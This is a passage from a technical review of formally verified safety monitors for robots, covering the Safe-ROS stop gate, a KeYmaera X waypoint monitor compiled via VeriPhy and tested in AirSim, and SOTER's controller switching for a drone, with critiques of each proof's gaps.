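Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes a contract for each method, stating what must be true when the method finishes. Dafny turns the code and its contracts into logical formulas, and an automatic solver tries to prove them for every possible input. Benjumea and colleagues rewrote the core logic of the Python gate in Dafny, leaving out the ROS messaging. Dafny proved three obligations, one for each method:

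- When the gate starts, its stop flag is off.
- When a message arrives from the agent, the flag takes the value of the message, true or false.
- When a velocity command arrives, the gate outputs zero if the flag is on and the unchanged command if it is off.

The third obligation holds for every command, so nothing the navigation software sends can move the robot while the flag is on. This is the strongest result in the case, and a guarantee about an untrusted planner has to take this form. The result is still modest, because the method is a single if-statement whose two branches match the two lines of the contract almost word for word, which a careful reader could confirm in a minute.

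The proof has gaps both before and after that if-statement. The flag is initially off, so the gate forwards every command until it receives a stop message from the agent. If the Java program fails to start, crashes or loses its connection before sending that message, the robot keeps driving without protection. Anderson and Dennis had suggested a watchdog timer for this kind of program, which would trigger a safe action, such as stopping, if the program didn't respond in time. As its developers describe it, the Safe-ROS gate has no such timer.

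The Dafny gate also produces output only when a new velocity command arrives. The stop message sets the flag but sends nothing to the motors. If move_base sends ten commands a second, this can delay the zero-velocity command by up to a tenth of a second. If move_base crashes just after sending a command to drive forward, the model never outputs a zero, and the robot stops only if its base has its own timeout. The team describes the property as covering both current and new commands, but the contract covers only new ones.

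The model also uses a different format for velocity commands, which consist of three whole numbers. Sample code from the robot maker Hello Robot shows that a real ROS command has six decimal numbers, three for straight-line motion and three for rotation. A Python gate that set the first three to zero but left the others unchanged would let the robot keep turning, and the model can't represent this mistake.

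The model also differs from the paper's description in how the robot starts moving again. In the model, only a message with the value false turns the flag off, but the agent's code sends only true, so the robot would never move again after its first stop. According to the description, the gate resumes forwarding commands once no new stop messages arrive. Either the description is wrong or the Python gate has a reset rule that the model lacks, perhaps a timer.

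A timer would create a new danger, because the gate would let the robot drive again if no new message arrived before the timer ran out. The agent's plan runs when too_close enters the list, which may happen only once for each obstacle, so the timer could run out with the barrel still in front of the robot. An older ROS package called stop_base avoids this by pausing and resuming the robot through explicit requests.

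The team published the Python code, but Dafny doesn't check it. Someone has to compare the code with the model by hand, and again after every change. The agent doesn't have this problem because AJPF runs its actual program.

The table lists the steps between an obstacle and a stationary robot, with the evidence for each.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The obstacle appears in the scan | Tests |
| A distance below 0.05 m produces too_close | Tests |
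| The agent responds to too_close by adding stopped | Model check, with no deadline |
| The stop message reaches the gate | Tests |
| The gate replaces velocity commands with zero | Dafny proof about a model of the gate |
| The robot stops before it hits the obstacle | Tests |

### Simulation and laboratory tests

The team first tested the robot in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using a model of a nuclear waste store. The robot had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. It came too close to walls and objects so often that the team had to adjust move_base's settings to keep the robot's paths out of unsafe areas. The agent still stopped the robot several times after that. Benjumea and colleagues take this as evidence that the safety program is effective and necessary. These stops are good evidence that move_base needed supervision with those settings.

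They then ran the real robot in a laboratory among cones and barrels. They moved some obstacles away from their positions on the robot's map, and moved others while the robot was driving. They report that the robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the threshold, but an obstacle that the scanner missed wouldn't count as a failure by this measure.

The paper doesn't give the number of trials, the robot's speed, the distances at which it stopped or a failure rate. A nuclear safety case needs a failure rate, which a handful of successful trials can't establish. A robot that fails to stop one time in eight still has about a 7 per cent chance of passing twenty trials in a row. The team plans further experiments, including deliberate faults and statistical simulation.

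The simulation and the laboratory tests also used different environments, so their results are hard to compare. The University of Manchester's project notice *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026) proposed simulating the laboratory itself, so that the same task could be run both in simulation and in the real laboratory.

### Is five centimetres enough?

Whether a robot can stop within 5 centimetres depends on its speed. If, as in the earlier braking example, it brakes at 2 m/s² after a 0.1-second delay, it needs 0.1v + v²/4 metres to stop from speed v. It can therefore stop within 5 centimetres only at about 0.29 m/s or less, a slow walking pace. At 1 m/s it needs 35 centimetres. AgileX Robotics' product page, *SCOUT MINI*, gives a top speed of 10 km/h, from which the robot would need about 2.2 metres.

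Even 0.29 m/s is optimistic. AgileX Robotics' *SCOUT MINI Research & Development Kit Pro* (2024), the robot's manual, lists a laser scanner that is accurate to within 2 centimetres and completes 10 or 20 scans a second. At the lower rate, waiting for the next scan can use up the whole tenth of a second. The reading then has to pass through the flattening program, a network connection, the agent and the gate.

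| Delay before braking | Error in measured distance | Highest speed at which 5 cm is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | None | 0.29 m/s |
| 0.1 s | 2 cm | 0.20 m/s |
| 0.3 s | None | 0.15 m/s |
| 0.3 s | 2 cm | 0.09 m/s |

Above these speeds, the robot has already left the recoverable set when the rule takes effect. Either capping the speed at the gate or making the threshold grow with speed would fix this. Some ordinary ROS software already takes speed into account. Watanabe's *safety_limiter package*, for example, predicts the robot's motion and limits its velocity to avoid a collision, though without a formal proof.

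A more basic problem is that the scanner probably can't measure 5 centimetres. The manual's parts list includes a RoboSense scanner whose range starts at 20 centimetres, and RoboSense itself gives a blind zone of up to 20 centimetres. Elsewhere, the manual describes a Velodyne VLP-16 on top of the robot. Clearpath Robotics' *Velodyne Puck* lists that scanner's minimum range as 90 centimetres. The ROS driver for Velodyne scanners discards any reading below a set minimum, so an obstacle that gets too close disappears from the scan, and the shortest remaining distance is to something farther away.

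The rule also concerns the distance from the robot, but the Java code compares 0.05 metres with the raw scan distances, which are measured from the scanner or another reference point on the robot. The Scout Mini is 63 centimetres long. If the scanner is above the middle, a barrel touching the front of the robot is about 31 centimetres from the scanner, six times the threshold. The code would need a threshold of about 36 centimetres to stop the robot 5 centimetres short of the barrel.

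With the RoboSense scanner, that correction would work for a barrel straight ahead, because the scanner's blind zone lies within the robot's outline. With the Velodyne, the barrel would disappear from the scan 59 centimetres from the front of the robot, so the threshold would have to be more than 90 centimetres. Both scanners would also miss low objects at close range, such as a brick on the floor. The scanner sits on a frame above the chassis and its lowest beam points 15 degrees downwards, so at 36 centimetres the beam has dropped only about 10 centimetres and would pass over the brick.

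The laboratory robot stopped for obstacles, so its set-up probably differed from the published code, perhaps through a larger threshold or a correction for the robot's body. The simulation results also suggest a difference, because Benjumea and colleagues report that the agent stopped the robot before it reached the threshold, and a rule that takes effect only below the threshold can't do that. Such a difference wouldn't affect either proof, because neither contains a distance.

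### Why only the application level

Benjumea and colleagues verified only the application level, meaning the programs that decide what the robot does. They left out sensor processing and the middleware, whose core message-carrying ROS packages they regard as unverifiable within this work. Gwendolen is poorly suited to describing image processing or path planning, AJPF can't handle probabilities, and sensor data vary too much for a deterministic model. They argue that if a verified, independent safety function oversees the unverified parts, "critical safety properties are always preserved" nonetheless.

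This is the argument behind the Simplex architecture, and it works for the planner. The gate's contract covers every command, so nobody needs a model of move_base. The argument doesn't work for perception and middleware, because the safety program relies on them too. The agent and move_base both use scans from the same scanner, processed by the same flattening program, so if the laser passes through a pane of glass, both miss the glass. The team wrote the agent in a different language from the navigation software and ran it outside ROS, which makes the two less likely to contain the same programming error, but both can still receive the same wrong measurement.

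The agent and the planner also share a computer, so a burst of heavy computation in the planner could delay the agent. ROS can't rule this out because it is not a real-time system, according to AgileX Robotics' *Development Guide*. The robot's operating system also has no safety certification. The developers acknowledge all these limits and say that a final version should have separate processors and redundant sensors.

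To verify a deadline, the developers suggest extracting a model from the agent's code and checking it with a tool for real-time systems, as Dennis and other colleagues had already done for convoys of vehicles. This would bring back the risk that a separate model differs from the program. It would also bound only the agent's own delay, so the travel time of messages would remain an assumption. The proofs leave out perception errors, message delays and the behaviour of the motors, so the developers limit the guarantee mainly to the agent's internal decisions.

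They also have no argument yet that the two subsystems together keep the robot safe. Stopping may leave it beside a source of radiation or in another hazardous place. While the flag is on, the gate blocks commands to reverse as well as to drive forward, so the robot can't back away from the obstacle. Someone may then have to enter the room to fetch it, which the robot was meant to make unnecessary. Anderson and Dennis list a robot that nobody can retrieve among the hazards for their boat.

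Benjumea and colleagues accept that a hardware cut-off could do what the safety program does now. A ring of whiskers would have no blind zone at 5 centimetres and wouldn't need Java, a network connection or a model checker. The argument for a verified program is that it could do things a switch can't, such as return the robot to a door, which is the team's example. In one possible design, the safety system would store waypoints and a verified module would guide the robot along them. This could get the robot out of a place where it isn't safe to stop. But following waypoints, unlike stopping, requires a position estimate, so the localisation software, which Safe-ROS now leaves among the untrusted components, would become part of the trusted base.

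## A ground robot following waypoints: a proof carried down to machine code

A monitor for a robot that follows waypoints needs a proof about motion as well as code. The Safe-ROS proofs contain no speeds or distances, so they can't show that the robot stops in time. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) modelled the motion of a car-like robot that drives along lines and arcs, proved that a rule for accepting commands keeps the robot on course and at the right speed, and generated machine code that enforces the rule. In a driving simulator, the untrusted controllers nearly always obeyed the rule. But the car's motion often departed from the model, and the proof doesn't apply when that happens.

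### Differential dynamic logic

The team wrote the model in differential dynamic logic, a logic for systems that combine a computer's decisions with continuous motion. A model in this logic is a hybrid program, which looks like an ordinary program but can contain differential equations and leave choices unspecified.

Bohrer and colleagues introduce the logic with a robot that moves in a straight line and can change its speed instantly. Let d be the distance to an obstacle, v the speed, V the top speed and T the longest time between two decisions. The program has three parts:

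| Part | Program | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| go | ?(d ≥ TV); v := ∗; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V) | If the distance is at least TV, choose any speed from 0 to V |
| stop | v := 0 | Set the speed to zero |
| move | t := 0; {d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T} | Let the distance shrink at rate v for at most T seconds |

A question mark introduces a test, and the logic discards any run that fails it. The command v := ∗ stands for the untrusted planner and sets the speed to any number.

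The safety formula is

d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ T ≥ 0 → [((go ∪ stop); move)∗] d ≥ 0.

The symbol ∪ means "either one", and the star after the outer brackets means "repeat any number of times". Square brackets mean "after every run". The whole formula means that if the robot has not hit the obstacle at the start, it never will, however long it drives. Because "move" may end at any moment up to T, the formula also covers every instant between decisions. Angle brackets, ⟨ ⟩, mean "after at least one run" and express liveness properties.

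### The proof in steps

The team proved its theorems in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for this logic. To prove a property of a loop, the user supplies an invariant J and proves that J holds before the loop starts, that each pass through the loop preserves J, and that J implies the property. Here J is d ≥ 0.

1. J holds at the start, because the formula assumes d ≥ 0.
2. J implies the safety property, because the two are the same.
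3. One pass through the loop preserves J.

Only the third takes any work. The robot may either go or stop, so both choices have to preserve J. If it stops, v is zero and the distance doesn't change. If it goes, the tests ensure that d ≥ TV and v ≤ V. In t seconds, where t is at most T, the robot covers vt, which is at most TV, so the remaining distance d − vt is at least zero.

For a robot with a top speed of 25 centimetres per second that decides every 0.22 seconds, TV is 5.5 centimetres. If an obstacle is 6 centimetres away, the robot may drive at full speed, which leaves it half a centimetre from the obstacle at the next decision, when it has to stop. At 5 centimetres, full speed would cause a collision, so the rule allows only a stop. The rule is stricter than necessary because it uses the top speed rather than the speed the planner chose. At 10 centimetres per second, the robot would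 cover only 2.2 of those 5 centimetres before the next decision.

This proof solves the differential equation, which is easy for straight-line motion and often impossible for more complicated motion. Platzer (2019), in *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes an alternative that works from the equation itself. The user proposes a condition and proves that the motion can't break it by comparing rates of change. For this robot a suitable condition is

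d ≥ v(T − t).

The inequality holds when the robot sets off, because d is then at least TV. Both sides shrink at rate v, so it continues to hold. Since t never exceeds T, the right side never falls below zero, so d never does either.

According to Platzer, fewer than 2,000 lines of KeYmaera X have to be correct for its proofs to be sound. An error in the rest, such as the proof search or the user interface, can't make it accept a false proof. However, KeYmaera X passes arithmetic questions to an outside program, either Mathematica or Z3, and relies on the answers being correct.

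### Curves, tolerance and speed limits

A real robot turns, and it takes time to change speed. In the two-dimensional model, the controller chooses an acceleration a and a curvature k, which is one divided by the radius of the turn, or zero for a straight line. The brakes can slow the robot by up to B, and the motor can accelerate it by up to A. The model gives the waypoint's position (x, y) as seen from the robot, with x pointing forward and y to the left. As the robot drives, the waypoint moves towards it:

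x′ = v(ky − 1), y′ = −vkx, v′ = a.

With k = 0 the first equation becomes x′ = −v, as in the one-dimensional example.

No robot follows an arc exactly, so Bohrer and colleagues widen each arc into a band with a tolerance ε on either side. A waypoint counts as reached when the robot is within ε of it. Each waypoint also has a minimum speed vl and a maximum speed vh, which apply only on arrival. On the way, the robot may drive faster than vh as long as it can still slow down in time.

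The monitor accepts a command only if it passes two tests. Feas (for "feasible") requires that the waypoint is ahead of the robot and that the chosen arc leads to it within the tolerance. The two speed limits must also be far enough apart that the robot can't go from one to the other in a single cycle. Go requires an acceleration that the motor and brakes can deliver and that doesn't make the robot reverse. The speed must also stay within the limits for the whole cycle, unless the robot has enough distance left to correct it.

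For a robot that is driving too fast on a straight line, "enough distance" means

vT + aT²/2 + ((v + aT)² − vh²)/(2B) + ε ≤ distance to the waypoint,

where the model takes the larger of |x| and |y| as the distance. This is the braking rule from earlier with two changes: the robot has to slow to vh instead of to zero, and the waypoint is larger by ε.

Suppose a robot approaches a waypoint at 10 m/s and must reach it at no more than 5 m/s, with T = 0.1 s, B = 4 m/s² and ε = 1 m. To hold its speed for another cycle, it needs about 11.4 metres, made up of 1 metre of travel during the cycle, 9.4 metres of braking and 1 metre for ε. To accelerate at 2 m/s² instead, it needs 11.9 metres. At 11.5 metres, the gate would therefore forward a command to hold speed and block a command to accelerate. On a curve, the rule multiplies everything except ε by (1 + |k|ε)², because the inner edge of the band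 is shorter than the outer edge. For a turn with a radius of 10 metres, the distance needed to hold speed rises from 11.4 to 13.6 metres. When a command fails either test, the fallback brakes as hard as it can.

### The safety and liveness theorems

The safety theorem assumes that A, B, T and ε are positive and that the robot starts in J:

J → [(control; motion)∗] (the robot is within ε of the waypoint → vl ≤ v ≤ vh).

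The invariant J holds when the robot is inside its band and full braking or full acceleration would still bring its speed within the limits before it reaches the waypoint. Because J is an invariant, the proof also shows that the robot stays inside the band between waypoints. Obstacles appear in neither J nor the theorem.

The minimum speed can conflict with braking as the fallback. A robot that stops within ε of a waypoint whose minimum is 3 m/s violates that limit, unless the software also switches to a waypoint with a lower minimum. Planners can avoid this by setting the minimum to zero wherever the robot may have to stop.

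By the liveness theorem, whenever the robot is moving forward and the waypoint is still ahead, some series of accelerations that Go accepts will bring the robot to the waypoint at a permitted speed. In the proof, the modelled robot first speeds up or slows down until its speed is within the limits. It then holds that speed, and its distance to the waypoint keeps shrinking.

The theorem shows that the robot can reach its goal, but the planner still has to choose the right commands. This is consistent with the earlier result that monitors can't make a robot reach its goal. The theorem rules out a monitor so strict that a moving robot could never get there. It doesn't cover a robot that the fallback has already stopped, because it assumes a speed above zero.

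The safety proof took 279 user interactions and the liveness proof 589. Most of these were simplifications that helped the prover's automation, which carried out 53,883 steps for safety and 225,607 for liveness. The users' hardest task was finding the invariants. For instance, the loop did not preserve the natural condition on speed, so they had to generalise it by hand. With the finished scripts, KeYmaera X can repeat the safety proof in 23 seconds and the liveness proof in 73. Reachability analysis, which the next case uses, usually needs less human work, but theorem proving can cover an unlimited time and area.

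The theorems hold for all positive values of A, B, T and ε, so the same proof can be reused for any robot that moves as the model predicts. For a robot with weaker brakes, only the braking value has to change.

### A controller check and a physics check

A proof about a model protects a real robot only if the model fits the robot. Platzer points out that renaming a file from "bouncing-ball" to "car" and proving it correct doesn't make any car safer. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) therefore derives runtime checks from the proved model to test whether the real system fits it. If it does, the properties proved about the model also hold for the system.

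ModelPlex compares the robot's state before and after a step, and asks whether the model could have taken the same step. KeYmaera X converts this question into a formula that a computer can evaluate quickly, along with a proof that the conversion is right. For the one-dimensional robot, with a plus sign marking new values, the main part of the controller check is

(d ≥ TV and 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V) or v⁺ = 0.

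The rest of the check covers details, such as whether the controller has reset the clock and left the distance reading alone. The physics check is

0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ T and d⁺ ≥ v(T − t⁺),

which is the condition from the second version of the proof, applied to the sensor readings.

Suppose the robot is 6 centimetres from an obstacle and drives towards it at 25 centimetres per second for 0.2 seconds. The model predicts a new distance of 1 centimetre, and the check requires at least half a centimetre. The check still passes if the obstacle has moved 3 millimetres closer in the meantime, but fails if it has moved 8 millimetres closer. If the robot had started 50 centimetres away, the check would pass even with the 8-millimetre shift. A departure from the model fails the check only if it takes the robot out of the safe region.

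The physics check also fails if a cycle takes longer than T, so this software, unlike Safe-ROS, tests its timing assumption in every cycle.

The monitor runs the controller check before a command reaches the motors, so the gate can replace a bad command in time. But it runs the physics check after the robot has moved, when it can only detect a problem that has already begun.

### From formulas to machine code

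The formulas use exact real numbers, which processors can't handle in general. Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *VeriPhy*, built a set of tools that turns the proved model into a program for an actual processor. The program, which they call a sandbox, repeats one loop. It reads the sensors, asks the untrusted controller for a command and applies the controller check. Then it sends either the command or the fallback to the motors, reads the sensors again and applies the physics check. The sandbox is thus monitor, gate and fallback in one. A separate proof supports each link between the model and the processor:

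| Link | What the proof establishes | Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The rule keeps the modelled robot safe | KeYmaera X |
| Sandbox | The loop with both checks and the fallback is as safe as the model | KeYmaera X, using ModelPlex |
| Arithmetic | A check that passes in computer arithmetic also holds for exact numbers | Isabelle/HOL, a general theorem prover |
| Source code | A program in the language CakeML carries out the sandbox loop | HOL4, another general theorem prover |
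| Machine code | The compiled program behaves like its source | CakeML's verified compiler |

The sandbox stores a lower and an upper bound for each quantity, both as 32-bit whole numbers. Comparing two quantities can give "true", "false" or "unknown". If the distance lies between 54 and 56 millimetres and the rule requires 55, the result is "unknown", and the gate uses the fallback. Rounding can therefore make the robot stop too early but not too late.

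To rely less on KeYmaera X, the team also wrote a program that rechecks its proofs. They proved in Isabelle/HOL that this program accepts only true formulas, as long as the arithmetic is right. Rechecking the one-dimensional example takes 6.5 seconds.

The trusted base still includes the cores of the two general provers, the arithmetic solvers, a hand-written program that reads the proofs, and definitions that the team translated by hand from one prover to the other. It also includes the operating system's memory protection and the code around the sandbox. Each user writes short C functions that read the sensors and drive the motors, and the proof assumes that these functions return the true values and carry out the commands.

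Timing is also a weak point. In the published loop, the sandbox calls the untrusted controller and waits for it to return a command. If the controller hangs, the sandbox never reaches its next check, and the robot keeps executing its last command. The physics check would detect the delay only once the loop resumed. The function that calls the controller therefore needs a timeout and is part of the trusted base.

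Bohrer and colleagues ran the one-dimensional sandbox on a GoPiGo3, a small robot controlled by a Raspberry Pi. The robot started 75 centimetres from an obstacle and drove towards it at up to 25 centimetres per second. Each cycle took 180 to 220 milliseconds, mostly because of the software that reads the distance sensor. In one test, a deliberately faulty controller jumped to full speed near the obstacle. The fallback took over about 4.6 centimetres from the obstacle, and the robot stopped about 2.6 centimetres from it. The sensor can be wrong by 3 centimetres either way, which is more than the remaining gap. The team had allowed a margin of about 3 centimetres for this error, and the gap came from that margin, not from the theorem.

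### Three tracks in a simulator

Bohrer and colleagues tested the two-dimensional monitor in AirSim, a simulator with its own detailed model of a car. Because other people built that model, the test was fairer than one the team might have written to match its own equations. The car drove three tracks: a rectangle with medium turns, a course with tight turns, and a large clover shape with wide, fast curves. The tolerance ε was 1 metre.

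The team first drove the tracks with a "bang-bang" controller, which always steers hard left or hard right. They also tried three proportional-derivative (PD) controllers, which steer more sharply the further the car is off course, and had amateur drivers steer for comparison.

| Track | Driver | Average speed | Controller check failed | Physics check failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Bang-bang | 4.3 m/s | 0.5% | 36.8% |
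| Rectangle | PD 1 | 6.32 m/s | 0.1% | 8.23% |
| Rectangle | PD 2 | 7.16 m/s | 0.1% | 8.5% |
| Rectangle | PD 3 | 12.6 m/s | 0.19% | 14% |
| Rectangle | Human | 9.92 m/s | 1.14% | 41.3% |
| Tight turns | Bang-bang | 3.78 m/s | 1.0% | 18.6% |
| Tight turns | PD 1 | 3.95 m/s | 1.0% | 3.95% |
| Tight turns | PD 2 | 4.43 m/s | 1.1% | 6.8% |
| Tight turns | PD 3 | 4.69 m/s | 4.7% | 11% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.66 m/s | 3.61% | 21.1% |
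| Clover | Bang-bang | Did not finish | – | – |
| Clover | PD 1, 2 and 3 | 29.5 m/s | 0.19–0.2% | 66% |
| Clover | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.29% | 48% |

The controllers rarely proposed a command that the monitor had to reject. The physics check failed far more often, and on the first two tracks it failed more often as the PD controllers drove faster. On the rectangle, PD 3 was twice as fast as PD 1 and failed the check 14 per cent of the time, compared with about 8 per cent for PD 1.

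The team reports no safety violations in any run, but it is unclear what this means for the clover. The paper attributes the failures there to "tracking error", meaning that the car strayed from its path. It defines safe waypoint following as staying within the tolerance of the path and obeying the speed limits, so a car that strays more than a metre does not meet that definition. The claim probably refers to something narrower, such as the speed limits at the waypoints or the absence of crashes.

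### When the physics check fails

The safety theorem applies to a real car as long as the physics check passes. If the check fails, the measured state has left the region where the proof holds. The car may still be safe, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. The sandbox then brakes, which is usually sensible, but the proof that braking works assumes the same physics that just failed the check. The guarantee can begin again once the car is back in J, because that is all the theorem requires of the starting state.

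Bohrer and colleagues write that the formal guarantees apply "most of the time", and that the physics check catches "the few cases" where they don't. This is fair for the PD controllers on the rectangle and the tight turns, where both checks passed at least 84 per cent of the time. It is wrong for the clover, where the physics check failed 66 per cent of the time, so the guarantee applied at most 34 per cent of the time. By the team's own standard, the car in a successful simulation should pass the checks "a large majority of the time", and no driver met that standard on the clover. The average pass rate across all nine combinations of track and PD controller is 72 per cent, but this obscures the failure on the clover, the fastest track, where a car needs the guarantee most.

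The paper says the monitor brakes after a failed check and then returns to normal control, but the clover speeds make it unclear whether the fallback worked this way in those runs. If the failure rates count control cycles, a car that braked fully in two out of three cycles would need an engine almost twice as strong as its brakes to maintain 29.5 m/s (106 km/h). In that case, either the fallback braked much more gently or the software only recorded the failures. Either way, the absence of accidents on the clover is little evidence of how well the fallback works.

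A larger tolerance would reduce the failures, and the theorem would still hold, but the planner would have to find wider paths. With ε at 1 metre, a car 1.8 metres wide already needs a clear strip of 3.8 metres. A more realistic model would avoid the need for wider paths but would require a harder proof.

### Perfect sensing and safe waypoints

The guarantee rests on two further assumptions that the physics check can't test. One is that the planner chooses safe waypoints, so the planner has to be trusted even though the steering software doesn't. Feas establishes that the robot can physically reach a waypoint, but not that the way is clear, so a waypoint behind a wall passes if the curve leads there. Bohrer and colleagues chose to leave out obstacle avoidance because proving it requires assumptions about how many obstacles there are and how they move, and they wanted a monitor that works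 without such assumptions. To avoid collisions, someone therefore has to check that every band is free of obstacles and every speed limit is low enough.

The other assumption is perfect sensing. AirSim doesn't explicitly simulate sensor errors, so the experiments didn't test this assumption. The team suggests enlarging ε to allow for a bounded error, but the theorem doesn't cover that use. If a real robot's localisation software is wrong by two metres, the robot can pass every check while driving two metres off its path.

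*Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2018) extends ModelPlex to sensors with a known maximum error Δ. The controller has to choose commands that are safe for every true value within Δ of the reading. The physics check becomes looser, since it passes if some true values within Δ of two successive readings fit the model. The paper also covers motors that don't carry out their commands exactly, for instance because a wheel slips.

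Comparing only two readings at a time leaves a gap. Suppose a sensor measures the constant speed of another vehicle with an error of at most 0.1, and its readings are 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74. Two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, so each pair looks normal. But the first reading means that the true speed is at most 0.60, and the last means that it is at least 0.64. Mitsch and Platzer therefore keep a running range of the values that fit all readings so far:

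| Reading | Range from this reading alone | Range from all readings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.40–0.60 | 0.40–0.60 |
| 0.58 | 0.48–0.68 | 0.48–0.60 |
| 0.66 | 0.56–0.76 | 0.56–0.60 |
| 0.74 | 0.64–0.84 | None |

An empty range means the sensor is drifting or the other vehicle is changing speed, and the monitor can react to either. The software needs to store only the current range, not the whole history.

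The paper also specifies when a fallback preserves the invariant. If the controller check fails, the fallback preserves it by replacing the command before it takes effect. If the physics check fails, the theorem guarantees this only for a fallback that steps in when the violation begins. A real monitor detects the violation at the next measurement, after the robot has already moved.

All this still assumes that the sensors never exceed their stated error, so it doesn't help when a laser misses a glass door. Allowing for sensor error also makes the checks much larger. For a model of a ground robot avoiding obstacles, the check contained 10,980 mathematical operations and comparisons after the program that simplifies it ran out of time. Mitsch and Platzer tested monitors in simulation for aircraft, a water tank and trains, but not for this robot.

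### Tests since 2019

In 2019 the team was preparing to run the two-dimensional waypoint monitor unchanged on a physical robot. Bohrer's project page, *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic*, lists tests on the Raspberry Pi robot and in AirSim, but no hardware test of the waypoint monitor. The machine code has therefore controlled a real robot only in the one-dimensional case, at no more than 25 centimetres per second. The page also mentions later work that rebuilds the method on a different logical foundation to make it more robust and cover more kinds of model.

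Others have since applied the logic to faster vehicles and learned controllers. In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) proved that a car on a highway keeps a fixed minimum distance from the car in front. Their starting condition compares where the two cars would stop if the rear car braked as weakly as the model allows and the front car braked as hard as the model allows. They use ModelPlex to connect this proof to a neural network that drives the car. Their talk has a section on the gap between the model and the simulator, the same gap that caused most of the failed checks in AirSim.

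## A surveillance drone: switching to a safe controller in time

The waypoint robot could fall back on its brakes, but a drone needs a fallback that keeps it flying. Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) presented *SOTER*, a programming framework that pairs each untrusted controller with a trusted one and generates a monitor to switch between them. They proved that the drone stays safe if the controllers meet a few conditions, then flew it in a simulator for 104 hours. It crashed 34 times. Each time, the monitor had switched to the trusted controller, but the computer ran that controller too late.

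### Two controllers and a decision module

The drone patrols a model city. An application picks the next place to visit, a motion planner works out waypoints, and a flight controller steers from one waypoint to the next. Desai and colleagues assume that all obstacles stand still and appear on the map, that there is no wind, and that the drone estimates its own state to within known error bounds.

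The team first tested two flight controllers without protection. The one supplied with PX4, an open-source autopilot, overshot at high speed and hit obstacles. The other, which the team built with machine learning, usually followed a figure of eight closely but sometimes strayed dangerously. Both were good enough to use most of the time.

A SOTER module contains three programs:

- The advanced controller is the untrusted one, such as PX4's. It is fast, and nobody has proved it safe.
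- The safe controller is the fallback. It is slower, and its designers have to prove that it keeps the drone safe.
- The decision module is the monitor. It runs once every Δ seconds and decides which controller's commands reach the drone.

The gate is a table of on/off flags in shared memory. Both controllers keep running, but only the one whose flag is on can send commands.

The decision module uses two sets of states, φsafe and a smaller set inside it, φsafer. Write Reach(s, ∗, t) for the reachable set from state s within time t under any commands at all. The switching rule is then:

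- If the safe controller is in charge and s is in φsafer, switch to the advanced controller.
- If the advanced controller is in charge and Reach(s, ∗, 2Δ) is not entirely inside φsafe, switch to the safe controller.
- Otherwise, change nothing.

### The conditions and the proof

The proof applies to any module that meets these conditions:

| Condition | Requirement |
|---|---|
| P1a | The decision module runs every Δ seconds, and both controllers run at least that often |
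| P1b | Both controllers send their commands on the same topics |
| P2a | From any state in φsafe, the safe controller keeps the drone in φsafe forever |
| P2b | From any state in φsafe, the safe controller eventually brings the drone into φsafer and keeps it there for at least Δ |
| P3 | From any state in φsafer, no commands can take the drone out of φsafe within 2Δ |

P2b is a liveness property. It ensures that the advanced controller gets the drone back, and the safety proof doesn't need it.

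The invariant has two parts. When the safe controller is in charge, the drone is in φsafe. When the advanced controller is in charge, no commands can take the drone out of φsafe within Δ. Suppose this has held up to time T, when the decision module runs. There are four cases:

1. The safe controller is in charge and stays in charge. By P2a, the drone remains in φsafe.
2. The safe controller hands over to the advanced controller. The drone is in φsafer, so by P3 nothing can take it out of φsafe before T + 2Δ. The decision module runs again by T + Δ, and until then the drone always has at least Δ in hand.
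3. The advanced controller hands over to the safe controller. The invariant held just before T, so the drone can't leave φsafe before T + Δ. By P1a the safe controller runs at least once in that time, and from then on P2a applies.
4. The advanced controller is in charge and stays in charge. The check has just established that the drone can't leave φsafe before T + 2Δ, so the reasoning of case 2 applies.

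The proof covers every command, so the designers need to know only the range of the advanced controller's outputs. If they computed the reachable sets for tilts of up to 20 degrees and the controller tilts the drone by 40, the drone can reach states that the decision module doesn't account for. Because the decision module always allows for the worst command, it will sometimes take over from a controller that was about to turn away from the wall.

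### Why the decision module looks two periods ahead

In Desai and colleagues' sample code, Δ is 150 milliseconds and the safe controller runs every 60 milliseconds. Suppose the drone passes the check at time zero and fails the next one, at 150 milliseconds. If the safe controller ran just before the switch, it next runs at about 210 milliseconds, and the drone follows the advanced controller's last command until then. A look-ahead of Δ would end at the second check, before the safe controller acts. Looking ahead 2Δ, or 300 milliseconds, covers the wait with 90 milliseconds to spare, and would be long enough even if the safe controller ran only once every Δ.

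A longer Δ makes the drone keep further from obstacles. Desai and colleagues leave the choice to the programmer.

The size of φsafer affects how often the controllers alternate. P3 guarantees that the advanced controller runs for at least one full period before the drone can switch away from it again. In the experiments, the team made φsafer as large as P3 allows, which gives the advanced controller the most flying time. But the drone then switches back to the advanced controller at the same boundary where it switched away, so near that boundary it could switch at almost every check. A smaller φsafer would prevent this, but the drone would spend more time under the slow controller.

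### Obstacle-free space is not enough

P2a is the hardest condition to meet. For collision avoidance, Desai and colleagues define φsafe as "the region not occupied by any obstacle" and state that the safe controller can guarantee safety from every location in it, which can't be true for a moving drone.

Suppose a drone is 2 metres from a wall, flying towards it at 5 m/s, and can speed up or slow down by at most 5 m/s². It needs 2.5 metres to stop, so it is already outside the recoverable set and bound to crash. The 300-millisecond look-ahead misses this because, even at full acceleration, the drone would cover only about 1.7 metres in that time. The drone therefore passes the check, and the advanced controller stays in charge.

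φsafe therefore has to be the recoverable set, not just the free space. SOTER's software may have used such a set, because in the sample code the safe controller reads the drone's velocity, and the decision module receives everything that either controller reads.

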